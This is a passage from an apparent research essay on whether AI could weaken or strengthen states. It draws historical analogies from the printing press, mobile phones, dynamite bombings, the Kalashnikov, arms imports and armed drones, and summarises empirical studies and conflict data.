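Boerner, Rubin and Severgnini (2021), in *A time to print, a time to reform*, found that towns with a public mechanical clock were 34 to 40 percentage points more likely to have a press by 1500. Clocks and presses needed similar mechanical skills to run and repair, so towns with people who had those skills could take up printing sooner. A technician who keeps an open-weight model running on a militia's server provides a similar capacity to adopt technology, which money alone does not buy. Towns full of skilled craftsmen might have welcomed new ideas even without a press, so it is harder to tell how much the press itself mattered. Boerner and colleagues tried to separate the two effects, again with instrumental variables, and concluded that clocks influenced the Reformation mostly through the press.

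Dittmar and Seabold's *New media and competition* studies what printers in European cities published between 1454 and 1600, and finds that content depended on competition between printers as well as on having a press. Competition pushed printers to offer something different instead of living on the safe work that could sustain a local monopoly. The study uses printers' deaths as a source of outside variation, since a death changes the number of competitors for reasons usually unrelated to a town's theology. Their summary for LSE Business Review reports that one more printing firm in a city cut the price of books by 25 percent. Protestant ideas spread further in cities where several printers were competing just before 1517, and the cities where they spread most were more likely to pass laws on public schooling and welfare.

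If this carries over to AI, the number of suppliers may matter as much as the ability of the best model. When a dozen companies compete and some release their models' weights, a group that one company turns away will usually find another model to produce its propaganda or code.

### What rulers gained from print and religious war

Governments and churches were using presses before Luther did. Church officials printed ordinances, papal decrees and propaganda for a crusade against the Turks. They also raised money by selling printed indulgences, which believers bought to shorten their time in purgatory, a practice that Luther attacked. *Print and Power in Early Modern Europe (1500–1800)* (Lamal, Cumby and Helmers, 2021) collects historical studies of the press "as an agent of power". Its subjects include policing by printed edict in sixteenth-century Milan, ordinances displayed at strategic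 points around Lyon in 1568, and printing for central authorities in the Low Countries from the fifteenth century onwards. In the Dutch province of Groningen, the city and the surrounding districts condemned each other in rival broadsheets, and local printers willingly worked for both sides.

The people who gained most from the Reformation already held some power. In many cities, councils or princes welcomed the preachers because they wanted a stronger position against the Church. But when peasants rose across much of Germany between 1524 and 1526, Luther rejected their grievances and the lords crushed the revolt.

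Cantoni, Dittmar and Yuchtman (2017), in *Religious Competition and Reallocation*, studied what happened to the Church's property. In their theory, rulers had always given the Church land, tax exemptions and a share of power in return for its blessing, and could give less once they had two churches to choose from. Protestant theologians at first wanted monastic wealth to go to pastors, schools and the poor, but they gave way because they needed princes to protect them.

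Cantoni and colleagues used records of 3,094 monasteries and found that the number near an average town in Protestant territory fell by more than two-thirds by 1600. In 16 of the 18 Protestant territories they examined, rulers took a significant share of the monasteries' wealth. By 1565, the ruler of Hesse was drawing 25,000 guilders a year from monastery lands, about a seventh of the state's revenue. Graduates of Protestant universities moved from church careers into administration, and builders turned from churches to palaces and government offices. Before 1517, Protestant and Catholic areas had followed similar trends on most of these measures, which is fairly good evidence that the Reformation caused the later differences. These rulers gained revenue and administrators, two of the main components of state capacity.

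Princes also gained quickly, and began seizing monasteries in the 1520s, within a decade of Luther's protest. The same upheaval weakened one authority and strengthened others almost at once, which does not fit a simple story in which rebels get a new technology first and governments catch up generations later.

Religious division later helped to start the Thirty Years' War (1618–48). Bosshart and Weigand (2025), in *Crisis, State Capacity, and the Rise of Autocracy*, tracked 2,230 towns in 478 German states from 1500 to 1789. The 863 towns that troops reached during the war became 10.7 percentage points more likely to lose their regional parliament, the assembly in which towns and nobles bargained with the ruler over taxes. This is a large change, since only 16 percent of all towns in the sample lost theirs. Direct taxation by the ruler rose by 88 percent from its usual level, and the number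 of military men a town produced doubled.

Armies might have marched through towns that were already changing, so Bosshart and Weigand read the commanders' secret letters and reconstructed 307 troop movements that leaders considered but never made. After the victory at Breitenfeld in 1631, for example, the Swedish king's council narrowly chose to march into southern Germany instead of attacking Vienna. The results were much the same when Bosshart and Weigand accounted for the routes that armies might have taken.

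The proposed explanation is that rulers who could organise food supplies spared their towns the worst of the plundering by unpaid soldiers, then kept the tax collectors after the war and used them without asking parliament. The effect came mainly from towns where the troops and the ruler were on the same side, which supports this account. Rulers in these towns also published more printed portraits of themselves and more warlike material. But in towns whose people had a history of suing their ruler in the Empire's high court, parliaments were no more likely to disappear after troops came through, which suggests that courts people already used gave some protection.

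Bosshart and Weigand compare towns, so their results cannot show that the weakest states gained most from the Thirty Years' War. Nor do they treat printing as a cause of the war. Still, after printing spread, the Church lost its religious monopoly, Germany went through a religious war in the 1540s and a far worse one after 1618, and many territorial states came out with more revenue, more soldiers and fewer checks on the ruler. Printing does not explain all of this. Ottoman armies were pressing on the Empire in Luther's day, and Sweden and other outside powers turned a local revolt of 1618 into a struggle for dominance in Europe. But anyone who argues that AI will weaken states because it helps rebels should explain why states would not again come out stronger. The war also complicates the comparison between destabilization within states and shifts in power between them, because a breakdown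 inside the Empire became a contest among great powers and changed their ranking.

### Mobile phones: more violence in Africa, less in Iraq

Researchers can study the link between communication and violence more closely with phones, because they can match the dates and locations of network coverage with those of attacks. In *Technology and Collective Action*, Pierskalla and Hollenbach (2013) divided Africa into grid squares and compared those with and without mobile coverage. They found that coverage substantially raised the probability of violent conflict. The result held in an instrumental-variable test and in a comparison of the same places over time. But violence was rare. Only 3.3 percent of the squares had any in 2008, according to Popular Science's *Can The Expansion Of Cell Phone Coverage Lead To Violent Conflict?*, so even a large proportional increase would leave most covered areas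 peaceful.

Their explanation is that cheap phone calls help armed groups coordinate. Each fighter is safer staying at home unless others turn out, and calls make it easier for leaders to gather people, move them and stop them deserting.

Protest seems to work in a similar way, at least in bad times. *Liberation Technology* combines mobile coverage maps for all of Africa from 1998 to 2012 with records of protests and surveys of who took part. Phones helped mass mobilisation, but this effect depended on economic downturns, which gave people more to complain about and less to lose by leaving work.

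In *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?* (2015), Jacob Shapiro and Nils Weidmann found the opposite effect on violence in Iraq. They compared the growth of the mobile network between 2004 and 2009 with records of insurgent attacks, first across whole districts and then in the smaller areas that particular towers served. Insurgent violence fell as coverage grew. With a phone, a civilian who knew where a bomb was buried could report it from home instead of taking the serious risk of walking to a police station. American and Iraqi forces could also listen to calls and locate handsets.

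Some of the disagreement may come from how attacks are recorded. Much of the data on African conflicts comes from news reports, and journalists are more likely to hear about an attack in a place with a phone signal. Weidmann later compared news-based records with military ones in Afghanistan and found this kind of bias, which would make phones look more dangerous than they are. In Iraq, soldiers recorded attacks whether or not the press heard about them. Pierskalla and Hollenbach have defended their result, and reporting bias may not account for all of it.

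The two findings can also both be right. Phones help rebels to organise wherever there is a signal, but informers help a government only if it has forces nearby that can act on a tip and people trust it enough to call. Iraq had well over 100,000 American soldiers for most of the period, while many of the African governments had no forces within a day's drive. In the illustrative contest used earlier, the challenger had a 4.8 percent chance against a state twenty times as strong. If phones raise the challenger's strength by half and the state gains nothing, that chance rises to 7.0 percent. If tips and intercepted calls also double the state's strength, the chance falls to 3.6 percent.

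Insurgents seem to have understood that mobile phones could endanger them. In Afghanistan, the Taliban forced phone companies to switch off towers at night and attacked some that refused, although their own fighters used phones too.

This is the most useful evidence here on AI because it shows the same tool producing opposite results under different governments. It is consistent with the prediction that a new technology weakens fragile states and strengthens capable ones, although comparing one country with a continent is a weak test. Phone calls were also of limited use because someone had to listen to them, translate them and decide which tips were true. AI can do part of that work, so surveillance might help even governments that have few analysts, though they would still need soldiers to send.

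### Mobile internet, trust and the protests of 2025

Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya studied opinion instead of violence in *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (2021). They matched the spread of 3G, the first mobile networks fast enough for ordinary web use, with Gallup surveys of 840,537 people in 2,232 regions of 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. On average, approval of the government fell as 3G arrived in a region. It fell more where the government censored newspapers and television but not the internet. 3G had no such effect where the government censored the internet.

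The information people gained was often true. After the Panama Papers, a 2016 leak of documents on offshore companies, people in regions with 3G became more likely to think their government corrupt. In Europe, as 3G spread, governing parties lost votes and populist parties gained them, but other opposition parties did not benefit. None of this is destabilization from within as used here, because a government that loses an election can still enforce its laws, and citizens who find out about real corruption may improve their government. Lower trust matters for the claim only if it makes revolt easier, and the survey evidence does not show that it does. The censorship result is also a reason to doubt any forecast that better information technology must weaken rulers, since the rulers who most feared the internet could filter it.

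Suddenly blocking social media can backfire. In September 2025 Nepal's government blocked 26 platforms that had failed to register with it. Young people were already angry about online posts about the luxurious lives of politicians' children, and on 8 September they marched on parliament. Police killed 19 people that day. The government lifted the ban, but the next day crowds burned the parliament building and the prime minister, K. P. Sharma Oli, resigned. More than 70 people died in all, and thousands of prisoners escaped. Protesters then debated on Discord, a chat service, who should lead an interim government. They favoured Sushila Karki, a former chief justice, who took office within the week after talks that involved the army.

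Protests over water and power cuts began in Madagascar later the same month, also organised by young people through social media. President Andry Rajoelina dismissed his cabinet but stayed in office. An army unit called CAPSAT ended his rule when it refused to act against the crowds on 11 October and joined them. Three days later its colonel took power, in the coup that brought Russian guards to the capital.

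Both governments lost office by force, so both cases count as destabilization from within. How much of this social media caused is less clear. CAPSAT had helped Rajoelina to power in 2009, when few people in Madagascar had mobile internet. In Morocco, young people organised large protests on Discord in the same weeks of 2025, and the government survived. Looking only at governments that fell leaves out cases like Morocco and so overstates the technology's effect.

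AI did not decide the outcome of any of these protests, and it is unclear whether it would have helped the organisers much. They could already reach most people their age within hours, and their grievance needed little explaining. AI could make messages more persuasive, but persuading the public was not the last obstacle in Madagascar, where the president fell when soldiers changed sides. A government that used AI to find organisers before the first march, or replaced some of those soldiers with machines, might have survived the same protests.

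## Dynamite and small arms: who gained from cheap weapons

Phones help people organise a revolt, but they still have to fight it, so cheap weapons are a more direct test of whether technology favours rebels. Two such weapons have a long enough record to study: dynamite, which Alfred Nobel patented in 1867, and the Kalashnikov rifle, which the Soviet army adopted in the late 1940s.

### The dynamite campaigns

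Nobel meant dynamite for mines and railways. Armies cared mostly about long-range artillery, and dynamite was too violent and unstable for that, so revolutionaries learned to use it in small bombs before soldiers did. Nobel's patents did little to limit its spread, and the reviews of Cronin's book in Law and colleagues mention as many as 125 versions on the market. By the 1870s a crowd had little chance against a modern army, and dynamite seemed to be what the historian Tim Messer-Kruse calls "the great equalizer" in BackStory's *Segment from Blasts from the Past*.

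Cronin collected reports of 1,291 bombings. *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones* (Hammes 2020) says that the vast majority took place within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory, and concludes that attacks spread as production did. That is plausible, but a circle with a radius of 150 miles covers about 70,000 square miles, more than the area of England. Manufacturers also had reason to build near mines, ports and industrial cities, which had plenty of angry workers as well as newspapers to report a bombing. To interpret the figure, we would need to know what share of Europeans and Americans lived that close to a factory.

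The campaigns killed fewer people than their reputation suggests. Jensen (2009), in *The International Campaign Against Anarchist Terrorism, 1880–1930s*, counts at least 160 people killed and about 500 injured by anarchists outside Russia between 1880 and 1914. That is fewer than five deaths a year across sixteen countries, far below UCDP's threshold for a single armed conflict. The count excludes victims of Irish nationalists and other non-anarchist bombers, but includes people anarchists attacked with guns and daggers. Anarchists or former anarchists killed seven monarchs, presidents and prime ministers between 1894 and 1912, more than any other terrorist movement. Jensen notes that daggers and pistols were often more practical than dynamite.

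Russia was far bloodier, with about 4,000 political murders in 1906 and 1907 alone. But anarchist terrorism there began only with the revolution of 1905, when central authority temporarily collapsed. Dynamite had existed for almost forty years by then, so its invention cannot explain the timing.

Jensen's survey, which runs to the 1930s, includes no case of a bombing campaign overthrowing a government. Some cases come close. In Portugal, gunmen killed the king and the crown prince in 1908, but the monarchy lasted two more years, until soldiers, sailors and armed republicans overthrew it. In Sarajevo in 1914, one conspirator's bomb missed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, and another conspirator shot him later that day. A few young men with cheap weapons had set off a war in which the armies of the great powers destroyed four empires.

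Spain is a stronger case of destabilization from within, but the army gained from it. Rival gangs tied to unions and employers murdered more than 700 people between 1919 and 1923, and anarchists assassinated the prime minister, Eduardo Dato, in 1921. General Miguel Primo de Rivera seized power in September 1923, giving the disorder as one of his reasons, and his dictatorship then suppressed the anarchists. Across all these campaigns, bombers sometimes helped to bring on a crisis, but no campaign put them in power.

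### How governments responded to the bombers

Britain passed a law against the criminal use of explosives in 1883, and Germany, Austria and Belgium followed within three years. International cooperation took longer. After an Italian anarchist killed Empress Elisabeth of Austria in Switzerland in 1898, European governments met in Rome, where police officials privately agreed to exchange more information. The conference also promoted a standard method of describing a suspect's face. In 1904 ten governments signed a secret protocol in St Petersburg on expelling and tracking anarchists. Italy, which did not sign, had been posting policemen and hiring informers across Europe and the Americas since an anarchist shot King Umberto in 1900.

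After Nobel patented dynamite, governments took about sixteen years to start passing laws and more than thirty to build the police networks. They survived that delay because the bombers could do so little damage in the meantime, and they would not have had thirty years to respond to a weapon that killed thousands at a time.

Writers disagree about what ended the bombings. Hammes credits European regulation of explosives and contrasts it with the United States, which failed to regulate them and had 216 bombings between 1867 and 1934. Jensen gives more weight to politics. In France and Italy, unions and socialist parties gave discontented workers another outlet, and the Italian prime minister Giovanni Giolitti denied anarchists publicity by treating them as common criminals. Good police work also helped, and Italian police seem to have stopped several plots against the king. But the violence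 continued in Spain, which had special laws and special police squads, tortured prisoners and crushed strikes, so laws and police were probably not enough by themselves.

Police methods could even make the violence worse. A dismissed informer who shot at King Leopold of Belgium in 1902 had bought the revolver with money from an Italian police officer. In Barcelona, another informer planted some of the bombs that the authorities were paying him to find.

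Some governments gained from the scare. Otto von Bismarck in Germany and Francesco Crispi in Italy exploited the fear of anarchists to pass laws that they then used against socialist parties, although the socialists did not support terrorism. In the United States, J. Edgar Hoover's FBI used card catalogues to track anarchists. The writer Steven Johnson argues in Next Big Idea Club's *The Epic Struggle Between Anarchists and the Surveillance State* that the state won because it organised information better. Jensen's European evidence suggests that this explains only part of the decline in anarchist terrorism, but police forces still gained files, detectives and foreign contacts during the period.

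### How the Kalashnikov spread

The Soviet Union kept the Kalashnikov to itself at first and did not even give it to North Korea during the Korean War. After 1956, Nikita Khrushchev used the rifle to win over allies and earn money, and factories in China, Egypt, Poland and East Germany were soon making it. Yugoslavia copied it without help.

Hammes explains that rebels wanted the rifle because it was light, simple and extremely reliable, and because at close range it made a small band at least the equal of many government patrols. Insurgents usually choose when to open fire, which increased their advantage.

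But low production cost was only part of the reason that poor fighters could get these rifles. Governments had paid for the factories, and they often supplied friendly movements for foreign policy reasons. Orwell's rule about simple weapons leaves out the possibility that most rebels get even an easily made rifle through a superpower.

Cronin connects the Kalashnikov with a rise in rebel victories. Using figures from the Correlates of War project, a database of conflicts, she reports that rebels defeated state forces 34.9 percent of the time between 1900 and 1949 and 55 percent of the time after 1950. She cautions that the rifle is not the only reason, and the dates suggest that it may not be a large one. The Vietnamese communists beat France in 1954, which falls in the later period but before the Soviets began to export the rifle. European empires were also giving up their colonies in these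 decades, and a colonial army can go home in a way that a national government fighting for its own capital cannot.

### Do arms imports cause civil wars?

Nobody has good worldwide figures on the rifles that rebels receive, because data on small arms start only in the 1990s and people who arm rebels hide what they send. In *The build-up of coercive capacities*, Pamp, Rudolph and colleagues therefore studied the government's side. They tested whether imports of tanks, aircraft, artillery and missiles by 137 countries between 1949 and 2013 made an internal conflict with at least 25 deaths in a year more likely to break out. Earlier studies had given contradictory answers. The question is hard to answer because a government that expects a rebellion will buy weapons in advance, so arms could arrive shortly before wars without causing them.

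Their first method uses an instrumental variable, as Rubin's study of printing did. Warships, satellites, air-defence systems and anti-submarine weapons are of little use against rebels, so a government that fears a civil war has no special reason to buy them. But governments that buy them for other reasons tend to buy tanks and aircraft too, to keep their forces balanced. Pamp and colleagues used purchases of the first group of weapons to predict purchases of tanks and aircraft, then tested whether the predicted amounts were related to new conflicts.

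The other method estimates the influence in both directions at once:

$$\text{Imports}=a_1\,\text{Onset}+b_1X+u$$

$$\text{Onset}=a_2\,\text{Imports}+b_2Z+v$$

"Onset" is the underlying tendency for a conflict to begin, and u and v stand for everything unmeasured. X and Z are lists of other facts about the country. Some facts, such as income, appear in both lists, but each list also needs at least one that the other lacks, to separate the effect of arms on conflict from the effect of conflict on arms. For instance, military spending appears only in X and mountainous terrain only in Z. The number of interest is a₂, the effect of arms on conflict after allowing for the reverse effect.

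Pamp and colleagues found with both methods that arms imports raise the risk of civil war. In a poor, unstable, mountainous country that has had a recent conflict and excludes many of its people from power, the estimated chance of a new conflict rises from 59 percent with no imports to 80 percent with the largest imports in the data. For a country like Denmark, it rises from 0.09 percent to 0.6 percent. They conclude that arms make civil wars more likely where people already have reasons to fight, but do not cause them by themselves.

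That contrast comes partly from the form of the model. It estimates one effect of arms for all countries and passes it through an S-shaped curve, which is flat near zero and steep in the middle. Any cause would therefore add more percentage points in a risky country than in a safe one. Proportionally, though, the risk rose more than sixfold in the safe country and by about a third in the risky one. The study is better evidence that arms imports raise the risk of war than that they do so only in risky countries.

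The instrument also has a weakness. Pamp and colleagues list corruption and military greed among the reasons governments buy ships and similar equipment, and a corrupt government may provoke a revolt whatever it buys. They checked whether these purchases had a separate link with conflict and found none, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out the problem.

One possible reason that arming a government fails to deter rebels is that they attack before the new weapons are ready. In the worked contest earlier, the challenger's chance of winning fell by two-thirds when only the state had AI. A challenger who expects such a fall has a reason to fight now, so a government that announces a large AI surveillance system could provoke an early attack. Alternatively, new weapons may make a government readier to use force, or their cost may leave less money for courts and public services that settle disputes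 peacefully. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Three ways of fighting a civil war

Rebels with rifles fight different kinds of war. *International System and Technologies of Rebellion* (Kalyvas and Balcells, 2010) classifies 147 civil wars by the weapons each side used in the first year. The wars began between 1944 and 2004, and each killed more than 1,000 people.

In an irregular war, the government has artillery and armour but the rebels have only light weapons, so they hide, ambush and avoid open battle, as in Peru and Nepal. In a conventional war, both sides have heavy weapons and fight along front lines, as in Bosnia. In a "symmetric nonconventional" war, called a "militia war" here, neither side has heavy weapons. In Congo-Brazzaville in the 1990s, for example, the army had fallen apart and even the president relied on militias. If only the rebels have heavy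 weapons, Kalyvas and Balcells expect a successful coup instead of a war.

| Type of war | Began 1944–90 | Began 1991–2004 | Average length |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Irregular | 67 (66%) | 12 (26%) | 113 months |
| Conventional | 28 (28%) | 22 (48%) | 40 months |
| Militia | 6 (6%) | 12 (26%) | 49 months |

After the Cold War, irregular wars fell from 66 to 26 percent of new civil wars, partly because the other two types became more common. New irregular wars dropped 40 percent, from about 1.4 to 0.9 a year, while new civil wars of all types rose from about 2.1 to 3.3 a year, with a peak in 1991.

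Kalyvas and Balcells attribute the change to the superpowers. The Soviet Union and its allies gave rebels weapons, money and training. Marxism also gave rebels a reason to think they would win, and the writings of Mao Zedong and Che Guevara offered a method of building a disciplined party in the countryside, governing the territory they held and wearing the army down. The United States mostly armed governments, though it backed some rebels, including the Contras in Nicaragua. Outside support made both sides stronger, but rebels gained more. Many would have been too weak to start a war without it, and with it they could survive against a much stronger army.

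Governments lost their patrons in 1991 as well. In parts of sub-Saharan Africa they became so weak that badly organised militias could challenge them. The breakup of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia left rival factions with tanks and artillery, and ten of the twelve civil wars in the new post-communist states were conventional.

The 1990s are a useful test of the Kalashnikov's importance, because cheap weapons poured out of the former Soviet republics just as irregular war declined. If rebels had mainly lacked cheap rifles, insurgencies should have multiplied. Militia wars did multiply, but mostly where the state had already lost its army or its foreign support.

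### Who wins, and how long it takes

*Does Warfare Matter?* (Balcells and Kalyvas 2014) examines how long the same wars lasted and how they ended. Irregular wars lasted more than nine years on average, at least twice as long as the other types even after adjusting for terrain, income, foreign support and many other factors. Governments won 66 percent of irregular wars, rebels won 11 percent, and 22 percent ended in a draw, meaning that the government had to make concessions. Rebels won about 40 percent of conventional wars. Half of militia wars ended in a draw.

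This contradicts the common belief that guerrilla war is the best weapon of the weak, and it is hard to reconcile with Cronin's 55 percent, although the two figures cover different sets of wars. Balcells and Kalyvas also say that their results on who wins are less robust than their results on how long wars last. In a second set of conflicts, rebels' advantage in conventional wars was no longer statistically significant, although governments still won fewer of those wars.

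There is also a problem of classification. Mao advised guerrillas to finish with a conventional attack once the army was worn down. Balcells and Kalyvas sort the outcomes by how each war was being fought when it ended, so an insurgency that follows this advice and wins counts as a conventional victory. Only twelve wars changed type along the way. But 11 percent of the irregular wars is only eight or nine rebel victories, so a few of those twelve could change the percentage a good deal. (They also ran the analysis using the type of war at the start.)

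Militia wars, in which both sides rely on light weapons, last only about four years on average, so cheap weapons alone don't seem to explain long wars. Long wars seem to occur when rebels are too weak to take the capital and the army is too clumsy to find them in the hills. Cheap weapons can help such rebels survive for a long time. Where the state is as poorly armed as the rebels, they are more likely to get a share of power.

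A low rate of rebel victory is also weaker evidence than it looks against the claim that AI will destabilize states from within. A government that wins after nine years may have been unable to police or tax whole provinces for most of that time, and losing territory counts as destabilization even if the capital never falls. Irregular wars are also more likely to involve severe violence against civilians. Balcells and Kalyvas estimate the chance at 12 percent, compared with 5 percent in conventional wars and 3 percent in militia wars, holding other factors at their averages.

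Balcells and Kalyvas suggest that irregular wars may strengthen the states that fight them in the longer run, because a fairly capable government learns to control its remote areas, while militia wars damage states that were already failing. They offer this as an implication of their results and did not measure state strength after the wars. *A Shakeup Is Coming for the Nation-State* predicts a similar split between strong and weak states for AI.

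### Foreign backing for rebels and governments

The best evidence that superpower rivalry helped sustain these wars comes from ten insurgencies under way when the Cold War ended. Four, in El Salvador, Guatemala, Nicaragua and Mozambique, soon ended. Those in Afghanistan, Angola and Somalia turned into conventional or militia wars. The three that carried on as before, in Cambodia, Peru and Colombia, were Marxist movements that relied mainly on local resources. Ten cases are few, but the pattern is what we would expect if foreign support had sustained most of the other seven.

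The wider statistics are less decisive. In their 2010 study, Kalyvas and Balcells compared the periods before and after 1991 without measuring foreign aid to each group. The Soviet collapse that year both cut off supplies and discredited revolution, so the effects of lost aid and lost belief are hard to separate. Only 33 of the 101 Cold War conflicts involved Marxist rebels. The 2014 study did measure outside support, and found that help for either side lengthened wars. Such help had no clear effect on who won, except in one alternative version of the analysis, where help for rebels made their victory more likely.

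Great-power rivalry fueled civil wars, but so did its end. New civil wars peaked in the year the Soviet Union broke up. This large shift of power between states ended the rivalry that had sustained many insurgencies, but it also created new countries with disputed borders and left weak governments without protectors.

The Kalashnikov is an imperfect comparison for AI, because rebels needed someone to make and ship the rifles but can download an open-weight model without a patron's permission. They may still want a patron for computing power, money and instructors. Kalyvas and Balcells think these parts of foreign support are what made insurgents formidable.

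Foreign backing still matters to governments as well. In Libya in 2011, NATO aircraft cancelled out the government's military advantage, and the rebels won a conventional war. The Taliban took Kabul in 2021 as American forces left, and rebels took Damascus in 2024 when Russia, Iran and Hezbollah could no longer do enough to save Bashar al-Assad. All three governments fell to domestic armed opponents after foreign powers joined the war against them or stopped fighting for them.

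## Armed drones: records of who uses them and to what effect

In Amaya's *Drones are becoming organized crime's weapon of choice in Latin America*, Paddy Ginn, an expert on organised crime, compares the small drone with the Kalashnikov because both are cheap, deadly and in common use. But the word "drone" covers very different weapons, and people who disagree about who gains from drones are often talking about different ones. A Chinese Mavic quadcopter, made for hobbyists, sells for under $5,000, according to allAfrica's *Is Africa Becoming a New Arena for Adaptive Drone Warfare?* (2026), and a fighter can rig it to drop a small bomb. The Turkish Bayraktar TB2 is closer to a light aircraft. It can fly for more than twenty hours and carries up to four laser-guided missiles. Kurtz, Lacher and Tull write in *The Myth of the Gamechanger* (2025) that cost and training put drones like the TB2 beyond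 the reach of most non-state groups.

### How many groups use them

The most widely quoted figures come from Armed Conflict Location & Event Data (ACLED), which logs violent events worldwide from news reports, local observers and other public sources. ACLED's *What's driving conflict today?* (2025) counts 469 non-state armed groups that had used drones in an attack at least once in the previous five years. Fifty-eight of them did so for the first time in 2025, and non-state groups flew drones in at least 17 countries that year.

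ACLED's figures suggest that growth in the number of groups using drones has slowed, although ACLED calls it exponential. If 58 of the 469 groups started in 2025, the other 411 started earlier, at about 100 a year over four years. Perhaps most of the groups that wanted drones already had them. The total is also cumulative, so a village militia that dropped one grenade in 2022 and then disbanded counts as much as an insurgency that attacks every day. Myanmar has hundreds of small militias that formed after the 2021 coup, and they may account for a large share of the total.

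The same review found that government forces took part in 74 percent of violent events in 2025, the highest share in ACLED's six years of global coverage. As more groups acquired drones, governments did a larger share of the fighting.

ACLED has recorded about 670 armed-drone events in Latin America since 2018, according to Amaya, more than 72 percent of them between January 2025 and 21 August 2026. That is roughly 24 a month, up from about two a month in the previous seven years. Of the 182 municipalities with such events, 97 are in Colombia. The Wall Street Journal's *The Deadly Drone War Terrorizing Colombia* (2026) reports that attacks by armed groups there now outnumber those in Mexico, where criminals began using armed drones earlier.

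Counts of drone attacks in Colombia differ widely. The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026) gives ACLED's count as 1 in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025, and the defence ministry's as 0, 61 and 333. The ministry presumably hears from its own patrols about attacks that no journalist covers, and it may count failed ones. UN (2026) used open sources and recorded 121 attacks in the first five months of 2026. At that rate the year would end with about 290, which is nearly double ACLED's total for 2025 but 13 percent below the ministry's. Whether attacks appear to be rising or falling therefore depends on which 2025 count is used for comparison. The UN's headline increase of 146 percent compares a quiet January, with 13 attacks, to a busy May, with 32. From February to May the increase was 45 percent.

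The Mexican counts are even further apart. The figures that Kempkey and colleagues cite add up to 600 cartel attacks between 2021 and mid-2023. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that NCITE, an American counterterrorism research centre, counted 221 from 2021 through 2025. These cannot be counts of the same thing. An army engineer who finds a home-made bomb with fins may log a drone attack, while a researcher working from news reports can count it only if somebody has written about it. ACLED's regional figures are much closer to NCITE's, as they imply fewer than 190 events in all of Latin America before 2025.

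In the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, good totals are harder to find, but armed groups' use of drones has clearly changed. Lawfare reports that the local branch of Islamic State used a drone in August 2022 to guide a ground assault on a Malian base. By May 2025, the group was attacking army positions at Eknewan in Niger with drones that explode on impact. That attack killed 64 soldiers, though the toll may include some killed by other means.

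### What the counts leave out

Each attack adds one to the total, whether it wounds nobody or empties a town. The number of deaths gives a first idea of how much harm each attack did.

| Attacker | Place and period | Attacks | People killed | Per attack |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Criminal groups | Mexico, 2021–25 | 221 | 77 | 0.3 |
| Armed groups | Colombia, January–May 2026 | 121 | 21 | 0.2 |
| Army | Mali, October 2023–September 2024 | 48 | 318 (casualties) | 6.6 |
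| Security forces | Haiti, March 2025–January 2026 | 141 | 1,243 | 8.8 |

The Haitian figures come from Human Rights Watch, as cited by Amaya, and the Malian ones from Kurtz and colleagues. The comparison is rough because Haiti's 141 are "operations", each possibly including several strikes, and Malian casualties may include the wounded. Even so, Haiti's government, one of the weakest in the world, killed about sixteen times as many people with drones in eleven months as Mexican criminals did in five years. Of the Haitian dead, 17 were children and at least 43 were adults who reportedly did not belong to any criminal group.

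Haiti's government did not gain control by killing more people. Gangs still held most of the capital, Port-au-Prince, when the count ended. Drones can also help armed groups even when they kill few people. CSIS's *Illicit Innovation* argues that merely knowing that the National Liberation Army (ELN), a Colombian guerrilla force, has armed drones is probably changing how the Colombian army plans its operations. More than 54,000 people fled their homes in the Catatumbo region, where the ELN launched an offensive in early 2025, and CSIS thinks drones contributed substantially to the displacement. But an attack in the Colombian town of Jamundí in April 2026 used at least 15 drones at once and wounded only two soldiers.

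In Mexico, cartels use drones against each other at least as much as against the state, especially in Sinaloa and Michoacán. When a cartel uses drones to drive a rival out of a valley, the government loses territory only if it controlled the valley before.

### Territory won and lost

Myanmar offers the best evidence that cheap drones can help rebels take ground. In *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups*, Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo (2026) find that Myanmar has had one of the world's highest rates of drone use by these groups since the 2021 coup. They attribute the rapid adoption to commercial parts, free technical knowledge, improvised workshops and networks through which groups taught one another. The rebels had no aircraft, so even a farm drone carrying a mortar shell gave them a new ability to attack from the air. In October 2023 an alliance of ethnic armies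 began an offensive in the north-east, using drones to bomb hilltop outposts before sending in infantry. By August 2024 the alliance held Lashio, the seat of a regional army command.

The army then bought large numbers of drones and jammers and trained units to use them. During 2025 it regained Lashio and took back the towns of Kyaukme and Hsipaw. That looks like an adoption lag of about two years, but drones only partly explain the reversal. China pressed the rebels to hand Lashio back and restricted their supplies, and the army had conscripted tens of thousands of men. At the end of 2025 rebels still held large areas, including most of Rakhine State in the west. The alliance's members were also established armies with their own territory and officers, the kind of group that Biddle would expect to make good use of a new weapon.

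In Sudan, both sides have had long-range drones for most of the war. The army got them from Iran and Turkey. The Rapid Support Forces (RSF), the paramilitary group fighting it, by most accounts got them through the United Arab Emirates, which denies arming the group. The RSF's leader blamed Iranian drones for his defeat in Al Jazirah state, according to Kurtz and colleagues. A few months later, in April 2025, the RSF used exploding drones against army bases in Al-Qadarif, far behind the front, according to allAfrica's *Sahel*. The army retook Khartoum that spring, and the RSF took El Fasher in October after a siege of about eighteen months. Drones let each side strike behind the other's lines, but the territory changed hands through sieges and ground assaults.

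Ethiopia's government has had one clear success with drones. In late 2021, Tigrayan rebels were advancing towards the capital in long columns on a few roads, and foreign-made drones helped turn them back. Since 2023 the same government has used drones against the Fano militias of the Amhara region, who hide in villages and hills, but the insurgency has continued. allAfrica's *Africa's Drone Wars Are Growing* argues that drones rarely deliver victory, and adds that in Ethiopia and the Sahel their reach depends on bases, radio relays and forward maintenance.

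Kurtz and colleagues, writing for the German research institute SWP, expect large drones to give a clear strategic advantage only where the enemy has no drones or air defences, fights in the open, and has nowhere to hide. This rule fits these cases fairly well, and all three conditions rarely hold at once. In Mali, the insurgents lack air defences and the north is mostly open desert, but they fight as guerrillas in small mobile groups. The army's drone strikes rose from 21 to 48 in a year, but after two years with the TB2 it had reported only one successful strike on a senior figure, a Tuareg leader. France had earlier killed many jihadist commanders, but the groups replaced them and kept growing.

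Reported successes may understate how much drones helped Mali's army, because a defeat that drones prevented would not appear in any of these records. One Malian officer said "we are still holding on" because of the drones. But fighters in the Sahel told Le Monde that, although army drones surprised them at first, they soon recognised the sound, hid and stopped gathering in groups (reported in ADF Magazine, 2025).

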